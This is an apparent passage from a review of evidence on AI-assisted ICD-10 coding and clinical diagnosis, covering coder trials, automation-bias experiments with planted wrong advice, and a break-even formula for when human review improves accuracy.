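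Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for the week, and they advise against attributing the time savings entirely to AI. A national switch to a new version of ICD-10-CM also ended the trial before the rotation was complete. Practice with the interface is a less likely explanation for the savings, because the coders had been able to use it for manual coding since February 2023.

A question about satisfaction appeared at random during the work, and the coders answered it 1,947 times, rating BioMistral highest. Coders with under ten years' experience were less satisfied with the software than their senior colleagues, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest this may be because senior coders can use the suggestions to check their own work, while junior ones are unsure how to judge them. Coders with a medical background were also less satisfied than those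 trained in health administration.

But all 1,947 answers came from ten people. A group such as "under ten years' experience" may have only a few members, and one person who dislikes the software can answer dozens of times. Dai and colleagues call these results exploratory for this reason.

The team also tested the models, though not the coders, on older records from a hospital in Taitung, in eastern Taiwan. BioMistral's F1 was 0.78 on test records from Kaohsiung and 0.62 on those from Taitung. BERT, an older language model, did much worse. Its precision fell from 0.88 on the trial's records to 0.14 on those from Taitung. Doctors in Kaohsiung mostly list the diagnoses in one section of the summary, while those in Taitung spread the relevant details over several. Some codes were also missing from the training records, such as Z86.16 for a history of COVID-19. A coder in Taitung would therefore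 have more wrong suggestions to reject and more codes to find, so any time saving seen in Kaohsiung might be smaller there or disappear.

### Reference codes saved by coders who saw the suggestions

According to the abstract of the Kaohsiung trial, AI reduced coding time "while maintaining accuracy". To show that accuracy was maintained, the researchers would have to compare codes entered with and without AI against an independent reference standard, but the article makes no such comparison. Instead, it reports how well each model's codes matched the coders' final codes, which measures the models' performance.

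The reference codes may also have depended on the software. The hospital's interface shows the suggested codes as a checklist with a confidence score for each, and the coder selects the final codes and saves them to a database (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision*). The reference codes for October to December 2024 came from eleven coders doing their routine work after the hospital had introduced the system (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Model selection meets clinical semantics*). The coders used AI for most cases in November and December, so many of them had probably seen a model's suggestions before saving the codes that the researchers used to score the models.

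Scoring software against records made with its own suggestions can raise its score when the coder makes a mistake. Suppose a patient has 8 correct codes and the software suggests 8, of which 6 are right. Its true F1 is 0.75. The coder accepts the 6 correct suggestions and one of the wrong ones, and finds one of the two missing codes. The saved record now has 8 codes, and 7 of them match the software's list. Scored against this record, the software has an F1 of 0.88, because accepting a wrong code and missing a correct one both raise the score.

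The effect was probably not large for BioMistral. Its F1 was 0.75 on the trial's records and 0.78 on records from 2019 to 2021, which coders had finished before the system existed. But the trial's records could have been harder for the model, for example because they used newer codes, so the lower score does not rule out some influence from the suggestions.

The weekly rotation would allow a better test, because the researchers could score each model separately on cases where coders saw its suggestions, another model's, or none. If coders tend to adopt what they see, each model should score highest on the cases where it supplied the suggestions. But a higher score could also mean that its suggestions reminded coders of correct codes they would otherwise have forgotten.

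To settle that, someone who had not seen any suggestions would have to recode a sample of records from both arrangements. At 22 minutes per record, the average for Taiwanese coders that Dai and colleagues cite, 200 records would take about 73 hours. That is little work for a trial with more than 10,000 records, and the recoding would also show whether AI had maintained the coders' accuracy.

A check is less informative when the reviewer can see the software's answer. In the 2024 study, a model based on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, chose a main diagnosis for 2,632 stays. Its F1 was 0.62 against the coders' choices. A senior coder, who was also one of the researchers, then reviewed the records alongside the proposed codes and judged the main diagnosis correct in 76% of cases. Part of the increase is legitimate, because a patient may have several conditions that could reasonably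 be the main diagnosis. Part of it could also be automation bias, and the two effects can't be separated in this study.

The other trials are less exposed to this problem because their reference codes did not come from the coders being tested. But Chen and colleagues do not say whether their ninth coder had seen the network's codes.

### Comparisons with the software alone, payment and patients

The Cleveland Clinic and CliniCoCo studies also scored the software alone on the coders' cases. ACDIS reports that the Cleveland Clinic coders who used the software were more accurate than the software alone. In the CliniCoCo study, junior and senior coders using the full system did better than the model alone, but interns using it did worse.

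The other three studies cannot answer this question. Chen et al. and Chomutare et al. report their models' accuracy on records from outside their trials. Dai et al. scored theirs on the trial's records but used the coders' codes as the reference, so a model could never appear more accurate than the coders.

None of the five studies measured whether suggestions changed what hospitals were paid, how many claims payers rejected, or what happened to patients. Dai and colleagues (2024) came closest, checking whether the software's codes and a coder's codes put a stay in the same major diagnostic category, a broad class containing many payment groups. Agreement averaged 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026) modelled the financial side of review in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, but they used simulated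 reviewers instead of working coders.

| Study | Coders | Different cases | Time with suggestions | Accuracy of final codes with suggestions | Software alone tested on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHIMA Foundation and Cleveland Clinic | 12 | 25 | 22% less | No loss | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 | 60 | No clear change | Median F1 up from 0.832 to 0.922 | No |
| Gao and colleagues | 9 | 10 | 30–40% less | Higher; F1 of 0.93 against 0.72 for senior coders | Yes |
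| Chomutare and colleagues | 15 | 20 | 123 seconds less on long notes, no clear change on short ones | 67% against 62% on long notes, 70% against 60% on short ones; neither significant | No |
| Dai and colleagues | 10 | 10,688 | Less with all three models | Not compared | Only against the coders' own codes |

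## Experiments with wrong advice: automation bias among clinicians

The trials with working coders measured the combined effect of right and wrong suggestions. If the software leads a coder to add five correct codes and two wrong ones, the score for that record may still go up. To measure the harm separately, researchers need to know when the advice is wrong and what the person would have answered without it. Most experiments of this kind involve clinicians making diagnoses. In three studies from 2026, the figures for the influence of wrong advice were 0.2%, 7%, 35% and 78%, and much of that spread comes from the use of different denominators.

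### Errors of commission and omission

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. Most experiments measure errors of commission, such as accepting a suggested pneumonia code when a later note rules pneumonia out. Errors of omission, such as missing kidney disease recorded on page 40 of the chart because the software did not suggest it, are harder to count.

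*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains automation bias in terms of attention. Researchers had usually treated this bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model for both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Someone who checks reliable software nearly always finds nothing wrong, so their attention moves to work where it seems more useful. If that is right, even conscientious experts can show the bias, and better software may make people check less.

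People can also show automation bias when they have only one task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that the bias depends partly on how hard the output is to verify. A coder can check some codes by reading one sentence, while others require reading the whole record.

A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues proposed measuring automation bias narrowly, by counting the cases in which a person first had the right answer and then switched to the computer's wrong one. In the studies the review covered, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases.

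### What to compare wrong advice with

In a typical experiment, researchers plant errors in some of the advice. They can then compare the answers of people who got wrong advice with those of people who got correct advice, with those of people who got none, or with the same people's earlier answers. The choice matters because a comparison with correct advice measures both the harm from the wrong advice and the loss of the help that correct advice would have given.

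In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 US clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. The clinicians judged two cases without AI, three with ratings from a standard AI model, and three with ratings from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

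Working alone, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. Accuracy therefore differed by 14.2 points between good and bad advice, and about four fifths of that difference came from bad advice making the clinicians less accurate than they were alone.

Other experiments have found far larger gaps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to give the radiologists confidence in the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.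 Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

The experiment began by building trust and used a 30% error rate, so it tests how strong the bias can get, and its figures are weak evidence of how often the bias occurs in a clinic. The scale also involves judgement, because a neighbouring category can look reasonable, much as a neighbouring ICD code can.

Some of the effect may occur with any advice, whether it comes from a machine or a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had. A coder might defer in the same way to a colleague's note or to the codes from a previous admission.

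### Trained physicians and ChatGPT's planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

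Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

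These averages cover all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in first-choice accuracy would be about 29 points on the three with wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

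The control group received correct advice, so the trial does not show how much worse the physicians given flawed advice did than they would have done alone. The flawed advice caused the whole gap between the groups if those physicians would have scored 85% unaided, but none of it if they would have scored 73%. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, harm from wrong advice explained most of the gap, but correct advice helped those clinicians only slightly. ChatGPT may help much more with written cases, in which case the benefit of correct advice would explain more of the gap.

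GPT-4o is well behind the models of late 2026, but that matters less here than in a benchmark because the researchers planted the errors. A newer model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but it would not necessarily make planted ones easier to spot.

### Wrong answers with convincing citations

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used mistakes the software had actually made. They tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw the answer and cited passages from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and passes what it finds to a language model. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

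With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Only one of the 46 physicians did worse with CORA than without it.

In 48 cases the physician had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17. (By subtraction, the other six spoiled answers came from cases in which CORA had agreed with the physician, so second thoughts also played a part.) Whether they gave way depended heavily on the citations:

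| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

The figures in the first row are imprecise. If three more physicians had resisted, the 35% would have been 48%, and Chanda and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who was already partly persuaded may have read the passage more generously. To settle this, researchers would have to vary the quality of the citations and the correctness of the answers separately.

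The physicians were sensible to pay attention to the citations. When only one of them, the physician or CORA, was right and a citation seemed to support CORA, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without proving the answer, and Chanda and colleagues found that the physicians could not reliably tell the difference. Lack of support also made physicians reject good advice as well as bad. Without a convincing citation, they turned down two thirds of the answers that would have corrected their mistakes.

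### Why the pathology studies report lower rates

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI model's estimates on the screen. A genetic test can fail if a sample has too few tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of a 25% threshold as the true value. In 560 assisted estimates, participants moved to the model's side of the threshold 67 times. They were right to do so in 29 cases and wrong in 38, or 7% of all assisted estimates.

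On average, the model still brought people's estimates closer to the truth, but it did slight net harm at the threshold, the only point where an error counts by this measure. A wrong code crosses a similar threshold when it moves a stay into another payment group. Some of the 38 changes probably had nothing to do with the model, since a person who estimates 24% one day might well estimate 27% two weeks later.

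*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a far lower rate. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without a model's prediction, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it. In 12 of the 5,264 assisted diagnoses (0.2%), a pathologist who had been right without the model adopted its wrong answer.

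That rate is so low mainly because the model was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 cases, and in 86 of those the pathologist had been wrong without it too. In the other 34, the pathologist had been right without the model. Pathologists were wrong with it in 12 of these (35%), the same proportion as in the dermatology study.

A simple formula connects these figures. Let w be the share of all cases in which the person would be right alone and the software is wrong, and g the chance that the person then gives way:

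share of all answers spoiled by wrong advice = w × g

| Study | Answers spoiled by wrong advice | Share of all answers | w | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 17 | 2.3% of 736 | 6.5% | 35% (17 of 48) |
| Guo and colleagues | 12 | 0.2% of 5,264 | 0.6% | 35% (12 of 34) |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 38 | 6.8% of 560 | Not given | Not given |

The two values of g match partly by luck, because with so few cases either could be anywhere from about 20% to about 50%. But the tenfold difference in harm between the first two studies comes from w, which is how often the software was wrong when the person was right, so it does not show that pathologists are more vigilant than dermatologists.

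In the same pathology data, the 12 harmful adoptions are 10% of the model's 120 errors. The final diagnosis matched the model's wrong prediction in 93 of the 120 (78%), but in 81 of those 93 the pathologist had also made a wrong diagnosis without the model. A hospital can use w × g to see how many errors the software will add, but g is a better measure of the reviewer as a safeguard.

The data from Guo and colleagues also show roughly how often people change a right answer for reasons other than wrong advice. When the model was right, pathologists who had been right alone switched to a wrong diagnosis in only 20 of about 4,350 cases, or 0.5%. The model's mistakes probably fall on harder cases, where people waver more, but the difference between 0.5% and 35% is so large that wavering probably doesn't explain most of it.

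The software's error rate may also affect g. When researchers plant errors in half of the cases, participants have many chances to notice that something is wrong, whereas a pathologist who sees about one error in 44 predictions has little reason to be suspicious. If the attention account is right, g will therefore rise as software improves. The total harm can still fall. If w falls to a tenth of its old value and g doubles, each error is twice as likely to get past the reviewer, but the software spoils a fifth as many answers as before.

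Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by giving participants only 10 seconds for half of the images. Participants wrongly gave up a correct answer equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 estimates in each case. But these wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and participants relied more on the model under time pressure across all images. A sudden countdown is a poor imitation of a backlog, which tires people over a whole shift.

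### Training, explanations and other remedies

Everyone in Qazi's 2025 trial had the same 20 hours of training, so the trial shows that this training is not enough to prevent automation bias, but it cannot show whether the training helped. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites a more encouraging flight-simulator experiment in which people did better after learning about automation bias and being told to verify the system. In another simulator experiment, making people responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. Working in crews did not help, so having two hospital coders review the same suggestions together may not help either.

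Professional experience seems to reduce reliance but not eliminate it. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong ratings more often than novices did but were still wrong more than half the time. In the tumour-cell study, people with more years in the field shifted their estimates less towards the model's.

Explanations have not clearly protected clinicians from wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues showed half of their clinicians heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. The heatmaps for the biased models sometimes highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, which should have warned the clinicians. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. This difference of about 2 points could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse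 with heatmaps to 7.2 points better.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment, in which AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. None of these studies shows that explanations make people both agree more with right advice and agree less with wrong advice, as a good remedy would.

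Highlighted evidence has a similar weakness. In the dermatology study, the software highlighted the relevant sentences in each cited passage so that physicians would not miss them. The model that did the highlighting was not given CORA's answer, so the highlights did not favour it. Physicians still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases in which a citation seemed to support a wrong one. However, every physician saw the highlights, so there was no comparison group, and the result might have been worse without them.

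Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* explains that this is meant to make them less likely to follow wrong advice. The dermatologists decided first and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, participants also answered first. Correct feedback then raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. Deciding first therefore does not remove the bias. Neither study can show whether it reduces the bias, because neither had a group that saw the advice from the start.

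*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the most promising result, from a second trial by the Lahore group. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was again deliberately wrong in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light showing the average rating that three language models from different families gave the advice. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

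The physicians may not have become more vigilant, because a red light marked the advice to doubt and they were partly relying on a second machine's output. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than real ones, since models that learn from similar text can make the same mistake. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which helped. Even so, a warning about a particular case seems more useful than a general reminder to be careful. The traffic-light ratings came from other models, whereas the confidence flags that Levy's participants ignored came from the same software as the labels.

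### From diagnoses to codes

Coders have an advantage over the clinicians in these experiments because they can usually find the answer in the record, for example in the discharge summary. A physician who doubts an AI diagnosis may have no way to settle the matter. If automation bias grows with the effort of checking, coders should resist wrong suggestions better when one sentence in the record refutes them than when the code depends on several documents or on the order of events.

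Showing the sentence behind each code would make checking easier, but the dermatology study suggests how this could fail. Suppose the software suggests pneumonia and highlights "pneumonia" in the admission note. If the discharge summary records heart failure instead, the code is wrong, but a coder who reads only the highlighted line will accept it. The same error can occur when the highlighted sentence describes a past illness or, for an outpatient, a "probable" diagnosis. For such codes, it would be better to show any later statement that contradicts the highlighted one.

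One wrong code usually matters less than one wrong diagnosis, but coders make many more decisions. A coder who handles 60 cases a day, with 8 pre-filled codes in each and 5% of them wrong, would see 24 wrong codes a day. If the coder let 17% of them through, as the median clinician did with wrong labels in Levy's experiment, about 4 would reach the bill each day. At 35%, about 8 would. Over 220 working days, that is roughly 900 to 1,850 wrong codes. Neither rate comes from coders, and the 35% applies only to cases that a person would have got right alone, so this calculation illustrates the scale and is not a forecast.

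Some automation bias happens before the coder sees the record. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Once a doctor has written that diagnosis in the record, a coder who enters the code for it is following the rules, and checking the code against the record cannot catch the error.

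There is little direct evidence on coders, because none of the five trials with working coders reports how often they accepted wrong suggestions. A list of suggested codes may also affect people differently from a single answer, because someone who sees ten codes expects to reject several.

A Japanese trial used a design that would suit studies of coding. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 physicians read 16 cases, with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for half of them. The list included the right diagnosis for only eight of the 16 cases, so the researchers could examine what physicians do when it is missing.

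A hospital that tests its coders with planted errors could likewise include a group with no suggestions and another with only correct ones. If coders accept about 20% of wrong suggestions, roughly 250 planted errors would be enough to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points, provided that coders do not differ much. With 10 coders and one planted error in every three records, each coder would have to code about 75 records, a little more than a day's work in Scotland. Clinicians in Levy's experiment varied widely in how many wrong labels they accepted, so it would be better to use more coders with fewer records each.

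## Person, machine, or both: does human review improve accuracy?

Reviewers who miss some wrong suggestions can still make the codes more accurate, as long as they fix more errors than they introduce. This gets harder as the software improves, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct codes that reviewers could change by mistake.

### The break-even point

Suppose the software gets a code right with probability p. The reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share f of its correct codes, for example by swapping one for a neighbouring code. Then:

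final accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

Take a reviewer who corrects half of the errors (c = 0.5) and spoils one correct code in 20 (f = 0.05). If the software is right 80% of the time, review raises accuracy to 0.76 + 0.10, or 86%. If the software is right 97% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to about 94%, by spoiling nearly 5% of all codes while correcting only 1.5%. The two effects cancel out when:

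p = c / (c + f)

For this reviewer, the break-even point is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. It depends heavily on f, the share of correct codes that the reviewer makes wrong. A reviewer who caught every error but made 5% of the correct codes wrong would break even at 0.95, while one who caught only half of the errors but made 1% of the correct codes wrong would break even at 0.98. With very accurate software, a hospital may therefore gain more by discouraging unnecessary changes than by training reviewers to catch more errors.

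The same reviewer can improve accuracy on some codes and reduce it on others. Suppose the software is right 99% of the time on the easiest 70% of codes and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 93.3%. In this example, reviewing everything lowers accuracy to 92.0%, but reviewing only the hard codes raises it to 95.1%. To review only the hard codes, the hospital has to know which ones they are, and the software's confidence is an unreliable guide when codes are new.

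The formula treats all errors as equally bad, although a false diagnosis on a bill may do more damage than a reviewer's mistaken change to a correct code. If it does five times as much damage, the break-even point rises from 0.91 to 0.98. The formula also leaves out accountability. A hospital may want someone to check codes that could lead to a false claim even if accuracy stays the same.

It also covers only the codes that the software proposes. Suppose a group of patients has 1,000 correct codes, and the software proposes 900, of which 873 (97%) are right, so it misses 127. The reviewer removes half of the 27 wrong codes and deletes 44 correct ones, but also finds 42 of the missing ones. The total number of wrong and missing codes falls from 154 to about 142. Review can therefore make the proposed codes less accurate and still improve the full set.

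The values 0.5 and 0.05 are illustrative, but two of the automation bias experiments allow rough estimates for clinicians. The dermatology software CORA alone was right in 87.5% of cases (calculated by subtraction), and the physicians who used it were right in 82.6%. They reached the right answer in 34% of the cases it got wrong (c) and a wrong answer in 10% of the cases it got right (f), so the break-even point is about 0.76. In the lung pathology study, the model alone was right in 97.7% of cases and the pathologists who used it in 91.7%. With c about 0.2 and f about 0.07, the break-even point is about 0.75.

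In both studies, the clinicians would have scored higher by copying the machine's answer every time. But they were making a diagnosis, and when they rejected a correct machine answer, it was often because they stuck to their own wrong one. A coder who starts from the software's list and looks for the sentence in the record that supports each code may reject far fewer correct answers.

### Codes chosen by people and by software

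Klang and colleagues compared nine language models with emergency physicians in a September 2025 *NEJM AI* study. Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* describes the method. The researchers gave each model the physicians' notes from 500 emergency visits to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. The model first described the main diagnosis in words. A search then retrieved 10 similar diagnosis descriptions, and how often each occurred, from a database of more than a million hospital records. The model used these results to choose the final code.

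Emergency physicians and two AI systems judged the codes without knowing whether a model or a clinician had chosen them. Models did better with the search than without it, and often did better than the physicians who had coded the visits. Even small open models performed well.

The study is good evidence that software can match a busy emergency physician at choosing one code, but a trained coder would be harder to match. It covered only the main diagnosis of patients who went home, so it did not test the long lists of secondary diagnoses that make hospital stays difficult to code. The AI judges may also have given higher scores to answers typical of a model. Most importantly, no physicians reviewed the models' codes, so the study cannot show whether review would have made them better or worse. Mount Sinai says the method should support human oversight, for example by suggesting codes or flagging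 errors before billing.

Physicians did better than software in a smaller comparison from Scotland, where many emergency departments record diagnoses as free text. Hartka, Alexander and colleagues, in *Mapping Free-Text Emergency Department Diagnoses to ICD-10 Codes*, had three physicians independently code 90 of these diagnoses. The physicians matched the agreed full code 76% to 79% of the time, and the software matched it 68% of the time. The software was a simpler kind that compares the meaning of phrases. If the physicians' own codes helped to settle the agreed answers, the comparison also favoured the physicians.

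An older study, *Large language models vs human for classifying clinical documents* (Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi, 2025), compared ChatGPT 4 with five volunteer coders who had more than 30 years' experience between them. It used 100 discharge summaries in which two earlier programs had both missed the main diagnosis. The summaries came from hospital stays in MIMIC-IV, and the diagnosis was always one of five conditions, such as sepsis or a heart attack. ChatGPT 4 and the coders were both asked whether each summary belonged under a given code, yes or no.

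ChatGPT 4's answer was yes for 22 of the 100 cases. The coders said yes for between 10 and 47, with a median of 22. The hospital had assigned the code in all 100 cases, so always answering yes would have earned a perfect score. The test therefore measured how often the coders and ChatGPT 4 missed a code, but not how often they would have added one that didn't apply.

The coders also had only the discharge summary and could not ask the doctor questions. Three of the five identified none of the 32 sepsis cases. The evidence for sepsis may have been elsewhere in the record, or the hospital's code may have been wrong. ChatGPT 4 is now several generations old, so its tie with the median coder is mainly of historical interest.

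### Physicians with and without a language model

The best-known trial of physicians working with a language model found almost no benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work through up to six written cases in an hour, using either the usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. Physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded the reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). As *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

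GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, but the physicians never saw the answers from those runs. The researchers had refined the instructions for the GPT-4-only runs over several rounds, while the physicians wrote their own prompts, and more than a quarter of all participants had used a language model at most once before. Goh and colleagues did not test why the physicians gained so little. Poor prompting is one possible cause, but coding software usually shows its list without any prompting.

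The scoring may also have favoured the model. Of the 19 points for each case, 15 were for naming plausible diagnoses and listing the findings for and against each, and only four were for the final diagnosis and next steps. A model can write out every relevant finding in seconds, while a physician with ten minutes per case may leave out the obvious ones.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. The model produced its own assessment, compared it with the physician's, and critiqued both. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the model's assessment first and 43 answered on their own before seeing it. The initial answers from those 43 served as the comparison without AI.

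| Study | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (means) | 75% | 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second | 87% or 90% |

The paper gives both figures for the AI alone, and neither group of physicians differed significantly from the AI. The 3-point difference between the groups could also be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion before answering scored 8.9% higher than those who answered first. Among those who answered first, the score for these decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12.

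Asking the physician to answer first unexpectedly influenced the model, which also received the physician's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% when it had not. The model had been instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's views. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested eight models and likewise found that a clinician's reasoning could push the AI towards better or worse advice. Coding software should therefore finish its list before it receives any codes the coder has entered, because a second opinion that repeats the first is of little use as a check.

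*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical advice, includes a larger and more recent randomised experiment. In it, 101 US physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases in April 2026. The cases were based on questions that family doctors had sent to specialists. For two cases the physicians could not use AI, for two they had GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything. A model graded the plans against a list of actions that specialists had rated, using an F1 score that gave more weight to dangerous errors. Its grades agreed with physicians' grades about as well as physicians' grades agreed with each other.

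The physicians did better with AI, but still worse than the leading models alone. When they used the AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case, and they often left out its good advice. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4, evidently because each included things the other had missed.

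Some of those omissions may have been harmless. Many concerned counselling or follow-up, which a family doctor may take for granted, and the grader often marked an action as missing if the plan only implied it. The specialists had also rated options that language models generated, so an action that only a physician would think of might not have counted. For coding, adding everything is riskier than these results suggest, because each unsupported diagnosis can be a false claim.

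Lists of possible diagnoses raise the same question of how well people choose from what the software offers. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested a system called PULSE on 82 difficult cases of hormone disorders. The system and the physicians each gave a first choice and three alternatives:

| | First choice correct | Correct diagnosis among the four |
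|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 57% | 79% |
| One senior specialist | 66% | 83% |
| Junior specialists | 35% | 58% |
| Residents (doctors in training) | 23% | 31% |

A reviewer who picked the right diagnosis whenever it was among PULSE's four suggestions would raise its accuracy from 57% to 79%. But one junior specialist included the right diagnosis among their own four in 63% of cases and put it first in only 15%, so picking out the right diagnosis is a separate skill from listing it. After seeing PULSE's answers, five junior specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial mistakes. The c in the review formula instead measures people's corrections of the software's mistakes.

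McDuff and colleagues (2025) studied top-10 diagnosis lists from AMIE, Google's medical AI system. According to *AI Consilium*, the system performed strongly on 302 published cases, both alone and as an aid to physicians. *AI Consilium* also cites two 2026 reviews in which physicians using language models did better on average than physicians alone, though the results varied and the risk of publication bias was substantial. The evidence that AI helps physicians is therefore fairly good, but there is much less evidence that adding a physician improves on the best AI alone.

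### When the pair wins and when it loses

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the main pattern. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better still, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance. The formula gives much the same result, because a skilled reviewer has a high c and a low f, and accurate software leaves little to correct.

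However, a less accurate coder or program can still improve the combined result if it makes different errors from the other. Suppose software is right 90% of the time and a coder working alone is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 2% of cases, so someone who always chose correctly between their answers would be right 98% of the time. If the coder is wrong wherever the software is wrong, the best possible result is 90%, and replacing the software's answer with the coder's can lower accuracy but never raise it.

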